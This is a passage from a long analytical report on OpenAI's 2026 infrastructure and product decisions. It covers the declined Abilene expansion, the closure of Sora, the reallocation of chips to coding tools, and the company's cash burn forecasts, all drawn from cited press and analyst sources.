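Nvidia (2026) promises far more than this, advertising "up to" a tenfold reduction in the cost of each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. That is a vendor's figure and an upper limit. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported that early tests at the research firm SemiAnalysis showed five times the performance per dollar when engineering samples ran DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

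Comparing two of OpenAI's campuses gives a more cautious estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the Shackelford campus will have computing power equal to 3.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $53 billion. Abilene, which uses Blackwell chips, has the equivalent of 1 million H100s for $31.2 billion. Shackelford would get about 2.1 times as much computing power per dollar. This estimate includes costs beyond the chips, and it measures the calculations the chips could theoretically perform rather than the text they produce.

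| Estimate | Gain in output per dollar | Output by year five after waiting (Blackwell now = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | 10 | 40 |
| Ibarra and colleagues' test | 5 | 20 |
| Epoch AI's two campuses | 2.1 | 8.4 |

Waiting is clearly better in all three cases, but the calculation counts every year's output as equally valuable, and a company that is short of chips may badly want them now. On the lowest estimate, OpenAI should still wait unless the first year's computing is worth more than 4.4 times as much as a later year's. Customers do pay well for chips they can use at once. Oracle said in September that expiring contracts for its GPUs had been selling for 20 percent more than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

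Newer chips don't always offer better value, either. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* lists a cost of $0.83 per million tokens for one Chinese model on an improved version of Blackwell, compared with $0.70 on the original, so no company should have waited a year for the improved version.

At Abilene, OpenAI did not really face this choice, because the expansion had no power for the first year. Blackwell chips bought for it would have sat in storage or gone into use at about the same time as Vera Rubin chips, so even a small improvement would have favored the newer chips. CoreWeave had its first Vera Rubin rack running in early June 2026, and Oracle planned to deliver its first racks to customers between September and November.

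So OpenAI had an excellent reason not to put Blackwell chips in the expansion, but it could have put Vera Rubin chips there instead, so that alone was no reason to refuse the site. The preliminary plans may have assumed Blackwell, but the companies had not signed a lease and could have changed them. The choice of chips was a reason to prefer other sites only if those sites would have power sooner, or if OpenAI expected to have too few Vera Rubin chips to fill all the sites.

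### Microsoft takes the site

Crusoe started looking for another tenant, and Nvidia helped. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia, which wanted to keep out chips from its competitor AMD, paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, but no deal with Meta followed. By March 11, Microsoft was in advanced talks for the site while Meta was still interested, according to The Information. On March 24, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had agreed to rent about 700 megawatts.

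Crusoe announced the project three days later. It has two buildings, each with 336 megawatts of IT power, and its own 900-megawatt power plant. Workers were already clearing the land, and Crusoe expected the first building to have power in mid-2027. Crusoe designed the buildings for the next generation of chips, which OpenAI could presumably have requested.

The mid-2027 date supports The Information's account of the power delay. Microsoft was willing to accept that delay, as well as the winter outage and Crusoe's expensive way of supplying electricity. The site was good enough to attract a tenant this rich within three weeks, so OpenAI must have refused it largely because of its own position: what else it had available, what it could afford, or what Oracle was asking.

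Microsoft's position was different in several ways. It could pay from its own profits, and it dealt directly with Crusoe, without Oracle in the middle. It was also trying to expand its own computing capacity, as The Decoder noted, and had less of it already on order at nearby campuses. (Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and rented computing power to it, so OpenAI may not have lost all use of the site, but Crusoe's announcement mentions only Microsoft's needs.)

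### Whether the other sites were better

OpenAI had four alternative campuses with Oracle. In June 2026, Oracle listed their contract and expected first-delivery dates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had estimated their total power in April.

| Campus | Planned total power | Contract | First delivery to customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | August 2025 | first half of 2027 |
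| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | September 2025 | first half of 2027 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | September 2025 | second half of 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | October 2025 | second half of 2027 |

Together they come to 6.9 gigawatts. That is enough for the whole 4.5-gigawatt agreement even if the agreement counts only IT power, which would bring the total needed to about 6.4 gigawatts. OpenAI could therefore turn down the Abilene expansion and still receive everything Oracle had promised, which is the best evidence for Katti's account.

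However, all four contracts date from 2025, months before OpenAI declined the expansion, so any redirected capacity went to campuses already in the plan. Michigan is the most likely replacement, since Oracle signed for it after the September announcement and it is larger than the expansion OpenAI refused. But the Abilene talks continued for months after that contract, which suggests that OpenAI considered both for a time. Reuters' source did not name the campus that would take the extra capacity, and Katti mentioned Wisconsin only as an example of a site under development.

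The other campuses were not clearly faster either. Shackelford might beat Microsoft's first building by a few months. Shackelford had 115 megawatts of power available by June, over a month early. Wisconsin and Michigan will probably be ready no earlier than Abilene would have been, though both can draw on the public grid and do not depend on a large gas plant.

New Mexico has turned out worse. Cleanview reported that the state's land office blocked a gas pipeline for the campus in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis now expects the site, which STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, to be delayed until 2029. Oracle's June schedule still had deliveries there starting in the first half of 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI gave up capacity it could have had in 2027, while nearly a third of the planned power at the alternative sites slipped by about two years. OpenAI could not have known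 this for certain in February, but a campus that needed a new pipeline was always a risk.

"Better" may therefore mean better for OpenAI at the time, because it already had enough capacity under contract, had no urgent use for more in 2027, and did not need to negotiate another expensive lease. That is a sensible business reason, but it is close to saying that OpenAI wanted less capacity than it had talked about in September. The Effingham project in Georgia shows that OpenAI had not given up on new sites for good, although power there does not start until 2028.

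### The Abilene campus in late 2026

The original campus went ahead, but more slowly than planned. Crusoe had finished the first two buildings in about a year. It was supposed to complete the next two in March 2026, according to building permits, but Epoch AI estimates they did not start operating until late May. On Oracle's September 10 earnings call, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power, had been handed over to the customer. He added that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there.

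Epoch AI lists the last two buildings as operational from November 1, which would complete the campus. It extrapolated that date from satellite images and the pace of earlier buildings, and had already moved it back from July, according to its *Changelog*. In September, Magouyrk gave no date for the two buildings.

With all eight buildings running, the campus would have the computing power of about a million H100s. Epoch AI's cost estimate of $31.2 billion is about half the $60 billion that a 1.2-gigawatt site would cost at the industry executives' figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. The executives may have been counting only IT power, which would explain part of the gap, since Abilene cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

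## The case that OpenAI moved scarce chips from video to coding

A third explanation of the spring's events is that OpenAI was short of chips, so it moved them from the video app Sora to coding tools, which earned more. When it turned down the Abilene expansion, OpenAI did not have enough chips for the products it was already running. All the leading AI companies were short of processing power in March 2026, for research as well as for customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). People who had worked at OpenAI described computing power shifting unpredictably between teams, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*.

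### Fidji Simo's message to staff

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees at a company-wide meeting to focus on coding and business users. The *Journal* first reported the news on March 16, but the meeting took place the week before, according to The Information. Arámburo (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, that OpenAI declined to comment. Simo's words therefore come from people who heard or read them.

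"We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Quartz. She called the success of Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, a "wake-up call". Anthropic had won over programmers with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision, and then released Cowork, a similar tool for other office work. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in these markets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

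Simo was asking OpenAI to put more resources into Codex, its coding agent, which was already growing fast. She posted on X that Codex had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January.

She did not say which projects would be cut. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were still deciding, and staff were to hear within weeks. AIScroll's *OpenAI Drops 'Side Projects' to Go All-In on Coding and Enterprise* listed advertising tools and medical agents as already shelved, but this seems to conflict with Arámburo's report and should probably be ignored. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) listed its own candidates for cuts, including Sora, the Atlas web browser, shopping in ChatGPT, consumer devices and an "adult mode" for sexual content.

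These projects fared differently. OpenAI had already retreated from selling goods directly in ChatGPT, and on March 24 it announced that it would close Sora. It halted adult mode the same month, according to *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra. Altman denied that the devices were in danger. Atlas was to become part of a larger app. Robotics, which also looked like a side quest, gained Sora's research team.

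There was some reason to doubt that the new priorities would last. In December 2025, when Google's latest Gemini model overtook OpenAI's on public rankings, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff to put ChatGPT ahead of other projects. Tech Brew noted that OpenAI kept releasing new products anyway. Closing Sora was the first sign that the company would stick to its priorities this time.

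### Sora's rise and decline

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that makes video from a written description, in February 2024. On September 30, 2025, it launched an improved model and a separate app in which users could put themselves and their friends into ten-second clips and share them in a TikTok-like feed. In its launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI compared the original model to GPT-1, an early and limited language model, and said it thought the new one might be video's equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI also hoped for some of the advertising money that short videos attract, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

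The app reached a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT, although only invited users in North America could use it. That figure comes from a post by Bill Peebles, OpenAI's head of Sora, quoted in BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025). The later figures are outside estimates. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* published monthly totals from the analytics firm Appfigures, and the February figure here combines two other reports.

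| Month | Estimated downloads |
|---|---|
| September 2025 (one day) | 0.5 million |
| October | 2.5 million |
| November | 3.2 million |
| December | 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million |
| February | 1.0 to 1.1 million |

Sora's downloads peaked in November only because the Android version came out that month. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* splits Appfigures' November total of 3.3 million into 1.9 million downloads on iPhones and 1.4 million on Android. Nearly 2.7 million people had downloaded the iPhone version by the end of October, so iPhone downloads were already falling in the app's second full month.

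In *OpenAI's Sora Reportedly Burns $1 Million A Day*, de Boer reports a much steeper fall, from 6.1 million in November to 1.1 million. The November figure is close to the total for September, October and November combined, so the comparison is probably between a three-month total and a single month.

Many people who downloaded Sora did not keep using it. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), the *Journal*'s account of the closure, cites figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that show Sora peaking at about a million users worldwide and later falling below 500,000. These appear to be daily users. Asplund gives about five million monthly users, which would mean that around nine in ten of them did not open the app on a typical day.

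OpenAI might have closed Sora even if it had plenty of spare chips. Part of the app's appeal had been making videos of famous people doing absurd things. OpenAI restricted this after complaints from the families of dead celebrities and from an actors' union, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says the restrictions reduced interest in the app. Competitors had also caught up, and Sora's best model ranked 19th on one public leaderboard for video generation by the time OpenAI gave it up, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

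### How many chips Sora used

Jin and Toonkel, citing one unnamed person, reported that Sora was losing "roughly a million dollars a day". Many other articles repeat the figure, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, but they took it from the *Journal*, so they add no independent support. OpenAI has not published a figure.

Asplund's estimate is 15 times higher, at $15 million a day. He also estimates that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of one chip's time and cost $1.30, which makes it possible to check both figures against the number of users:

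$15,000,000 ÷ $1.30 ≈ 11.5 million clips a day

$1,000,000 ÷ $1.30 ≈ 770,000 clips a day

With 500,000 daily users, the higher figure works out to 23 clips per person per day and the lower one to about 1.5. The app allowed roughly five free clips a day. Some paying customers made longer videos, and developers used Sora through their own software, but they probably could not have made up the difference. The lower figure, from the *Journal*, is much more plausible for early 2026.

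By the same estimates, if each of the 770,000 daily clips took 40 minutes of chip time, Sora needed about 513,000 hours of chip time a day, or around 21,000 chips running around the clock. That is more than two and a half times the 8,000 chips in the first stage of Stargate UK, though many of Sora's chips were probably older than those planned for Britain. The estimate for Sora rests on one anonymous source and one outside analyst, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

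Sora's million dollars a day came to $365 million a year, less than half a percent of the roughly $80 billion OpenAI was on course to spend in 2026. Closing Sora would hardly have changed the company's finances, but 21,000 chips would have been very useful to a team that could not get enough of them.

OpenAI also canceled its next video model after working out the cost, according to Jin and Toonkel. Sora's researchers were about to start training the model, which would have made videos inside ChatGPT, and as late as mid-March the company still planned to offer video there. Jin and Toonkel give no figure, but they note that video models are far more expensive to create than language models, so canceling this one may have freed more chips than closing the app did.

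### Why coding can earn more per chip

When chips are scarce, it can make sense for a company to close a profitable product. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, and one product brings in $3 for every hour it uses a chip while another brings in $6. Both are profitable, and a company with spare chips should run both. But if it has no spare chips and the second product has customers waiting, the company earns $3 less for every hour a chip spends on the first product instead of the second, so it should close the first.

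Sora was far from passing this test. At $1.30 a clip, someone who made five free videos every day would have cost OpenAI about $195 a month. A ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month would have used up the fee with about 15 clips. Users spent $367,000 in the app in January 2026, about $12,000 a day, according to Appfigures estimates in ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. Most of Sora's income came from ChatGPT subscriptions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people subscribed for the videos.

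Businesses pay for coding agents because programmers are expensive. If an agent saves an engineer a few hours a month, even a $100 subscription is a bargain. Employers can also check whether the software works. "Coding is a domain with clearer ROI", or return on investment, Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew. Consumers, by contrast, could choose from several good chatbots and video generators, many of them free.

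Coding agents also use a lot of computing power, and customers will pay for more of it. To fix a bug, an agent may read dozens of files, write a change, run the program, read the error message and try again, running the model many times at each step. The technology analyst Benedict Evans noted that one engineer's agents could use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a month. On April 9, the day it paused Stargate UK, OpenAI added a $100-a-month subscription for people who wanted to use Codex more heavily. Customers who pay by usage bring in more money as they use more computing power, but the heaviest users on a flat subscription can still cost OpenAI more than they pay, as they did with Sora.

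Coding's advantage over video is mainly that someone will pay for the result, not that text is cheaper to produce. Robin Wigglesworth of the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *OpenAI*, wrote that by some estimates a ten-second Sora clip cost 2,000 times as much as a text answer. Asplund puts the ratio at about 100, perhaps because he has a longer answer in mind. But a coding agent may produce hundreds or thousands of pieces of text in a single job, so the job can easily use as much computing power as a video.

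OpenAI is itself a large user of Codex. In *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, says he gets more coding done than ever without writing "a single line of code". If Codex helps the company's engineers and researchers work faster, the chips it runs on help produce the next model even when no customer is paying for them. Video offered less of this benefit. Jin and Toonkel reported that some OpenAI researchers, who could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips, were surprised by how large Sora's share was, because video neither made much money nor improved the language models.

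OpenAI did not publish what Codex earned per chip in the spring of 2026, so outsiders cannot make the comparison directly. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI gave computing power to the uses with the most "long-term economic value". Those are not necessarily the uses that bring in the most revenue now, which may explain why robotics survived.

### The end of the Disney agreement

When OpenAI closed Sora, it lost Disney as a partner. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the agreement was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash fee for the characters. Disney had also planned to show Sora videos on its streaming service, and was preparing to use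 a business version of Sora for marketing and special effects.

On the evening of March 23, teams from Disney and OpenAI met to work on a Sora project. Half an hour after the meeting ended, Disney's team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora*, 2026). "It was a big rug-pull," the person said. Many Disney executives heard less than an hour before the public announcement the next day, according to Jin and Toonkel. Some of Sora's own staff learned on the morning of the announcement, a day after OpenAI had published a blog post about Sora's safety standards.

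OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down the partnership. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the deal had never closed and that no money had changed hands. One said the companies were looking for another way to work together, but by March 29 Jin and Toonkel called the relationship "effectively dormant".

The lost Disney investment suggests that OpenAI was short of chips rather than money. Disney's $1 billion would have covered 1,000 days of Sora's losses at the reported rate, almost the whole three years of the agreement. If those losses had been the only problem, OpenAI would have had a good reason to keep the app open at least until Disney paid. But the money could not have bought many extra chips for delivery that spring.

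OpenAI gave up an investment from Disney worth nearly three times Sora's yearly losses, which fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of cash. This evidence is not conclusive, however. Disney's characters would probably have attracted more users and increased Sora's losses, and OpenAI would have had to give Disney shares in return. OpenAI may also have thought that dropping Sora entirely would please investors before it sold shares to the public.

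The way OpenAI handled the closure fit the new strategy less well. It gave Disney almost no warning, even though Disney had agreed to become a major customer and was discussing company-wide use of ChatGPT, which was the sort of business Simo wanted to win.

### Spud and the freed chips

Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed more computing power for the coding and business products that would run on it. Axios, citing The Information, wrote on March 24 that Spud's initial development was complete. OpenAI therefore wanted Sora's chips mainly to run Spud, since most of the training was over.

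DeepLearning.AI says OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to Spud before announcing the closure, while Jin and Toonkel describe only the need to free up chips. An unnamed source told Reuters that Sora had left other teams with less computing power, but did not name the teams.

OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood linked Sora's closure to the company's narrower focus and to growing "compute demand", in a statement to The Verge reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. Neither she nor the spokeswoman quoted in the *Journal* mentioned Spud. The claim that Sora's chips went to that model comes from unnamed sources.

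OpenAI shut Sora down in stages. The app and website closed on April 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Developers could keep using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, until September 24. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* confirms that the company shut down the API on that date and offers no direct replacement. Some chips were therefore still used for video for six months after the announcement, although developers paid for that use and probably needed far fewer chips than the app had. Customers could spend unused Sora credits on Codex.

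OpenAI has not returned to making videos, but it has discussed letting another company do so with Sora. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles was starting a company with Katzenberg, the Hollywood executive, to make video models for filmmakers. The following month, OpenAI was in talks to let the new company adapt and sell Sora in return for shares, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a summary of another report by The Information. They had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Neither company had announced a deal by early December.

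These talks fit the chip explanation rather well, because OpenAI would keep a financial interest in video while another company provided the chips. The talks also suggest that OpenAI still valued the technology but found the cost of running it unacceptable.

### The plan for a super app

OpenAI planned to extend Codex well beyond programmers. It was building what it called a "super app", a desktop program combining ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. Users could ask it to write software, analyze data or book a trip, and it would carry out the steps. Reuters reported that Simo's title changed from CEO of applications to CEO of AGI deployment to reflect the plan. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that can do most things people can.) About ten days later she went on medical leave.

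Heath visited the Codex team on the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Sottiaux told him that within six months AI would change all "knowledge work" the way it had changed engineering. Coding agents can help with other office work because much of it consists of handling files and operating programs. For example, if someone asks which of a firm's customers are spending less, an agent can write a short program to search the sales records, run it and draw a chart, without that person needing to see the code.

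Alexander Embiricos, who leads the Codex product, wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them choose between "modes". They would type a request as usual, and the software would decide whether it needed an answer or several minutes of work.

Both men had an obvious interest in believing that their product would spread. Programming also suits agents better than most office work does, because an agent can run its code, see that it has failed and try again. There is no similar test for a legal memo or a marketing plan, so a person has to check it, which takes up some of the time saved. But OpenAI was not alone in believing that customers wanted such a tool, since Anthropic had already made the same bet with Cowork.

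### Benedict Evans's objection

Evans (2026) argued in his March 22 newsletter that Sora, the browser, the devices and OpenAI's other side quests were experiments "to try to find something more durable than a commodity model". AI models are becoming a commodity, he wrote, meaning that customers can get much the same thing from several companies. A social network is hard to leave because people's friends are on it, and a device or browser gives the company that makes it a direct route to customers. By dropping the experiments, OpenAI might earn more now but have nothing to protect it later.

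Anthropic's success lends this some support. Evans mentioned data from the payments company Ramp suggesting that Anthropic was rapidly taking business customers from OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed the sample as too small. But if the data were right, business customers could switch suppliers quickly, and any OpenAI won back might leave again.

One answer is that OpenAI had already run the experiment with Sora and knew the result. The app lost half its daily users within months, so it was not becoming a social network that people would find hard to leave. If OpenAI had kept it open, it would have used chips every day and learned little more. This does not justify dropping every experiment, and OpenAI kept the devices and made the browser part of the super app.

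A better answer is that coding agents may become hard to leave as well. A company that gives an agent access to its software, sets up its permissions and trains employees to work with it has some reason not to switch suppliers. Evans himself observed that a commodity can be very hard to make, as with computer chips, where fewer leading manufacturers remained with each generation. If only two or three companies can afford to keep up with the best models, they may all do well even though their products are similar. OpenAI needed revenue and faster research to remain one of them, and Codex offered some of both.

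Evans is probably right that coding gave OpenAI no lasting advantage over Anthropic in March 2026. But OpenAI was losing business customers, so it could not wait long for an experiment to produce results.

### What a chip shortage explains about the data centers

The dates help explain why OpenAI was giving up data centers even though it had too few chips. Sora's chips were already running in March 2026, while the Abilene expansion would not have had power until 2027. OpenAI could not have used that site to run Spud before then, so turning it down did not worsen the immediate shortage.

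But refusing the site would have worsened any shortage in 2027. OpenAI could safely refuse it only if it expected to have enough chips by then, and it did have other large campuses under contract. Wigglesworth similarly wrote that Sora's demand for computing power was a problem "until all of OpenAI's massive data centers are actually completed".

But if OpenAI expected the shortage to end within a year or so, it could have suspended Sora, or limited it to paying users, and kept its next video model for later. Instead, it closed Sora for good. That makes sense if Sora had failed anyway, or if OpenAI expected coding agents to use all the new chips as well. But if it expected coding agents to need that many chips, it should have wanted every site it could get. Codex had two million weekly users in March, and Embiricos wanted to offer it to 450 times as many people. A chip shortage can explain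 closing Sora or continuing to expand, but not giving up capacity for 2027.

OpenAI was still interested in data centers and was still expanding, though more selectively. On the day it announced Sora's closure, Altman handed responsibility for safety and security to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing computing power, Axios reported, again citing The Information. The company also planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report that Evans mentioned.

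This selectiveness may have contributed to the pause of Stargate UK, though OpenAI never gave it as a reason. OpenAI had planned the British chips for customers who needed their data to stay in the country, such as ministries and banks, and chips reserved for those customers earn little when they aren't being used. Codex customers around the world could have used the spare capacity, but OpenAI could serve them from places with cheaper electricity. By the standard OpenAI applied when it closed Sora, a small British data center was a poor use of chips unless local customers would pay considerably more.

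Xin, Zhang and Liang, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, saw Sora's closure as part of a broader move from expansion to a "more pragmatic effort" to streamline the company. That may be a fair description of the whole spring, but it could fit a company saving money as well as one saving chips. Saving money and saving chips are different over a few months, because no amount of money could get a new data center built by April. But a company with enough money can usually get more chips within two or three years, and Altman was now spending his time raising money.

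## The case that OpenAI was short of money

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had signed letters of intent for another 30 gigawatts of computing capacity that would cost about $1.4 trillion, according to The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026*. That was roughly 100 times its revenue for the year. When Brad Gerstner, one of OpenAI's investors, asked Altman on a podcast how the company would pay, Altman replied, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

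Some critics thought this was enough to explain OpenAI's cutbacks in the spring of 2026. In their view, the company had promised more than it could pay for and needed to show restraint before selling shares to the public.

The promises could work on paper, but they left little room for error. The Economist put OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Annualized revenue reached $20 billion by the end of that year, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At the same rate, another 30 gigawatts would bring in about $316 billion a year. Recovering the cost of the chips and buildings within five years would take $280 billion a year, before electricity, interest and staff. OpenAI would have had to sell nearly 17 times as much computing power without cutting its prices. It was likely to need to back out, which letters of intent usually allow.

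### The leaked accounts for 2025

The most detailed figures for OpenAI's finances come from its leaked 2025 accounts. Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticizing the AI industry, published the figures in 2026, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while the net loss grew from $5.09 billion to $38.5 billion, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster*. Costs were reportedly about $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Yet OpenAI burned only about $8 billion in cash in 2025.

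The operating loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including some that use no cash, such as paying employees in shares. The net loss also includes gains and losses from outside the daily business. The largest was a $41.55 billion loss connected with OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Investors held rights that they could convert into shares, and American accounting rules treated those rights as a liability, something the company owes. Such rights generally become more valuable as the company does, and the accounts record the increase in the liability as a loss, so OpenAI recorded the $41.55 billion loss without paying that amount to anyone.

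Adding that item to the operating loss gives $62.47 billion. Zitron found a total net loss of $60.35 billion, so OpenAI presumably had about $2 billion of other income, such as interest. OpenAI then assigned $17.87 billion of the loss to other owners of parts of the business. That should leave about $42.5 billion, and Gizmodo does not explain the remaining $4 billion difference.

The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether OpenAI could pay its bills. A person familiar with its finances told the *Financial Times* that the loss was closer to $8 billion without one-time costs. But removing the conversion alone leaves a loss of $18.8 billion, so this person must have either excluded much more or been describing the cash burn.

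The operating loss exceeded the cash burn by about $13 billion. Share-based pay probably explains much of the difference. Some may also come from unpaid bills or prepaid subscriptions, neither of which would make the business cheaper to run in the long term.

Computing power was OpenAI's main expense. The company's costs from Microsoft alone came to $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs and more than its revenue. Nearly $10.5 billion of the Microsoft costs was for research and development, probably mostly training.

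It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's revenue covered the cost of serving its customers. In November 2025, Zitron published leaked Microsoft figures in which the cost of running OpenAI's models exceeded its revenue for the first half of the year. But The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an adjusted gross margin of 33 percent for 2025, meaning that a third of revenue was left after the cost of providing the service. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the adjusted margin leaves out something large, such as the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. The difference matters because a company that makes money on its customers can always save by training less, but growth alone won't rescue one that loses money on them.

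### Forecasts of cash burn

OpenAI's forecasts changed quickly. The table combines The Information's figures, as The Decoder reproduced them, with those in Stan and The Information's December report. The first three five-year totals are sums of the yearly forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | surplus of $14 billion |
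| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | $69 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $179 billion |
| May 2026 | not reported | not reported | about $305 billion |
| July 2026 | not reported | not reported | $278 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | not reported |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected its profits at the end of the decade to more than cover the cash it burned before then. In February 2026, it forecast that it would burn $179 billion over the same five years. It also expected to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, more than the $30 billion of revenue it expected that year.

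The July total for cash burn was about $99 billion higher than February's. Most headlines treated it as alarming, though Stan pointed out that it was $27 billion lower than May's. The documents may define burn slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large an increase since February. If OpenAI hoped its spring cutbacks would reduce its long-term need for cash, they were far too small.

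The December figure for 2026 was $20 billion above the February forecast, even though OpenAI expected $5 billion more revenue. It was therefore on course to spend about $25 billion more than planned, or roughly $80 billion instead of $55 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, attributes the overrun to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, an upcoming consumer device and tougher competition. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

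The forecast for 2027 fell, however. In February, OpenAI expected to burn $82 billion over 2026 and 2027 together, and by December it expected $85 billion. If the new forecast is right, most of the overrun is money that OpenAI spent a year early.

This depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion in 2027. In February, OpenAI expected only $62 billion for that year. If it earns only that, it will have $43 billion less than it now expects. It could make up some of the shortfall by running its models less, but only where its contracts allow it to pay for less capacity. If the contracts do not allow this and it cannot cut costs elsewhere, it will burn $83 billion that year.

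### Missed targets and Friar's reported warning

In late April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and several monthly revenue targets in early 2026. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly warned colleagues that the company might struggle to pay for future computing contracts. She and Altman called the claims "ridiculous" in a statement to Reuters (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*). It is unclear whether they were denying the missed targets, the warning or both.

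The missed user target was probably the least serious part of the report. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was still $100 million above its own forecast. The missed revenue targets were more worrying because OpenAI had planned its spending around rapid growth.

If the report is accurate, Friar's warning bears most directly on the data centers. She was worried about contracts that OpenAI had yet to sign or start paying for, and the Abilene expansion would have been one of them. She was not saying that the company couldn't pay its current bills.

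Shares in Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia and AMD fell after the report, and the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies dropped about 1.5 percent. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities told Estrada that this was "an overreaction" and that his firm would be "buyers of Oracle". Wedbush sells investment research, so Ives was promoting a recommendation as well as assessing OpenAI. His firm argued mainly that consumer and business demand for OpenAI's products was still strong. It was, but OpenAI had lost money in 2025 even as its revenue more than tripled, so strong demand did not mean it could afford more data centers.

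OpenAI gave a similar answer from its press account on X, citing "breakout Codex growth" and "a compute strategy built to accelerate". The company had paused Stargate UK less than three weeks earlier.

Zitron holds his view as firmly as Ives holds the opposite one. The *Financial Times* confirmed Zitron's 2025 figures but seemed much less worried by them. The *Guardian*'s findings about "phantom investments" in Britain support the doubters' case only indirectly, because they do not show that OpenAI lacked the money.

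### How much cash OpenAI had in the spring

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had roughly $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025. Under the February forecast, it would have had $15 billion left at the end of 2026 and would then have burned $4.75 billion a month. Without new money, it would have run out around the beginning of April 2027, shortly before the Abilene expansion was due to have electricity.

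In February, OpenAI was negotiating to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation of about $750 billion. In late March, it announced $122 billion in funding at a valuation of $852 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) describes the $122 billion as "committed capital", so investors may not have handed it all over at once.

OpenAI turned down the Abilene expansion several weeks before March 9, while it was still negotiating the funding round. It paused Stargate UK on April 9, after announcing that it had the money.

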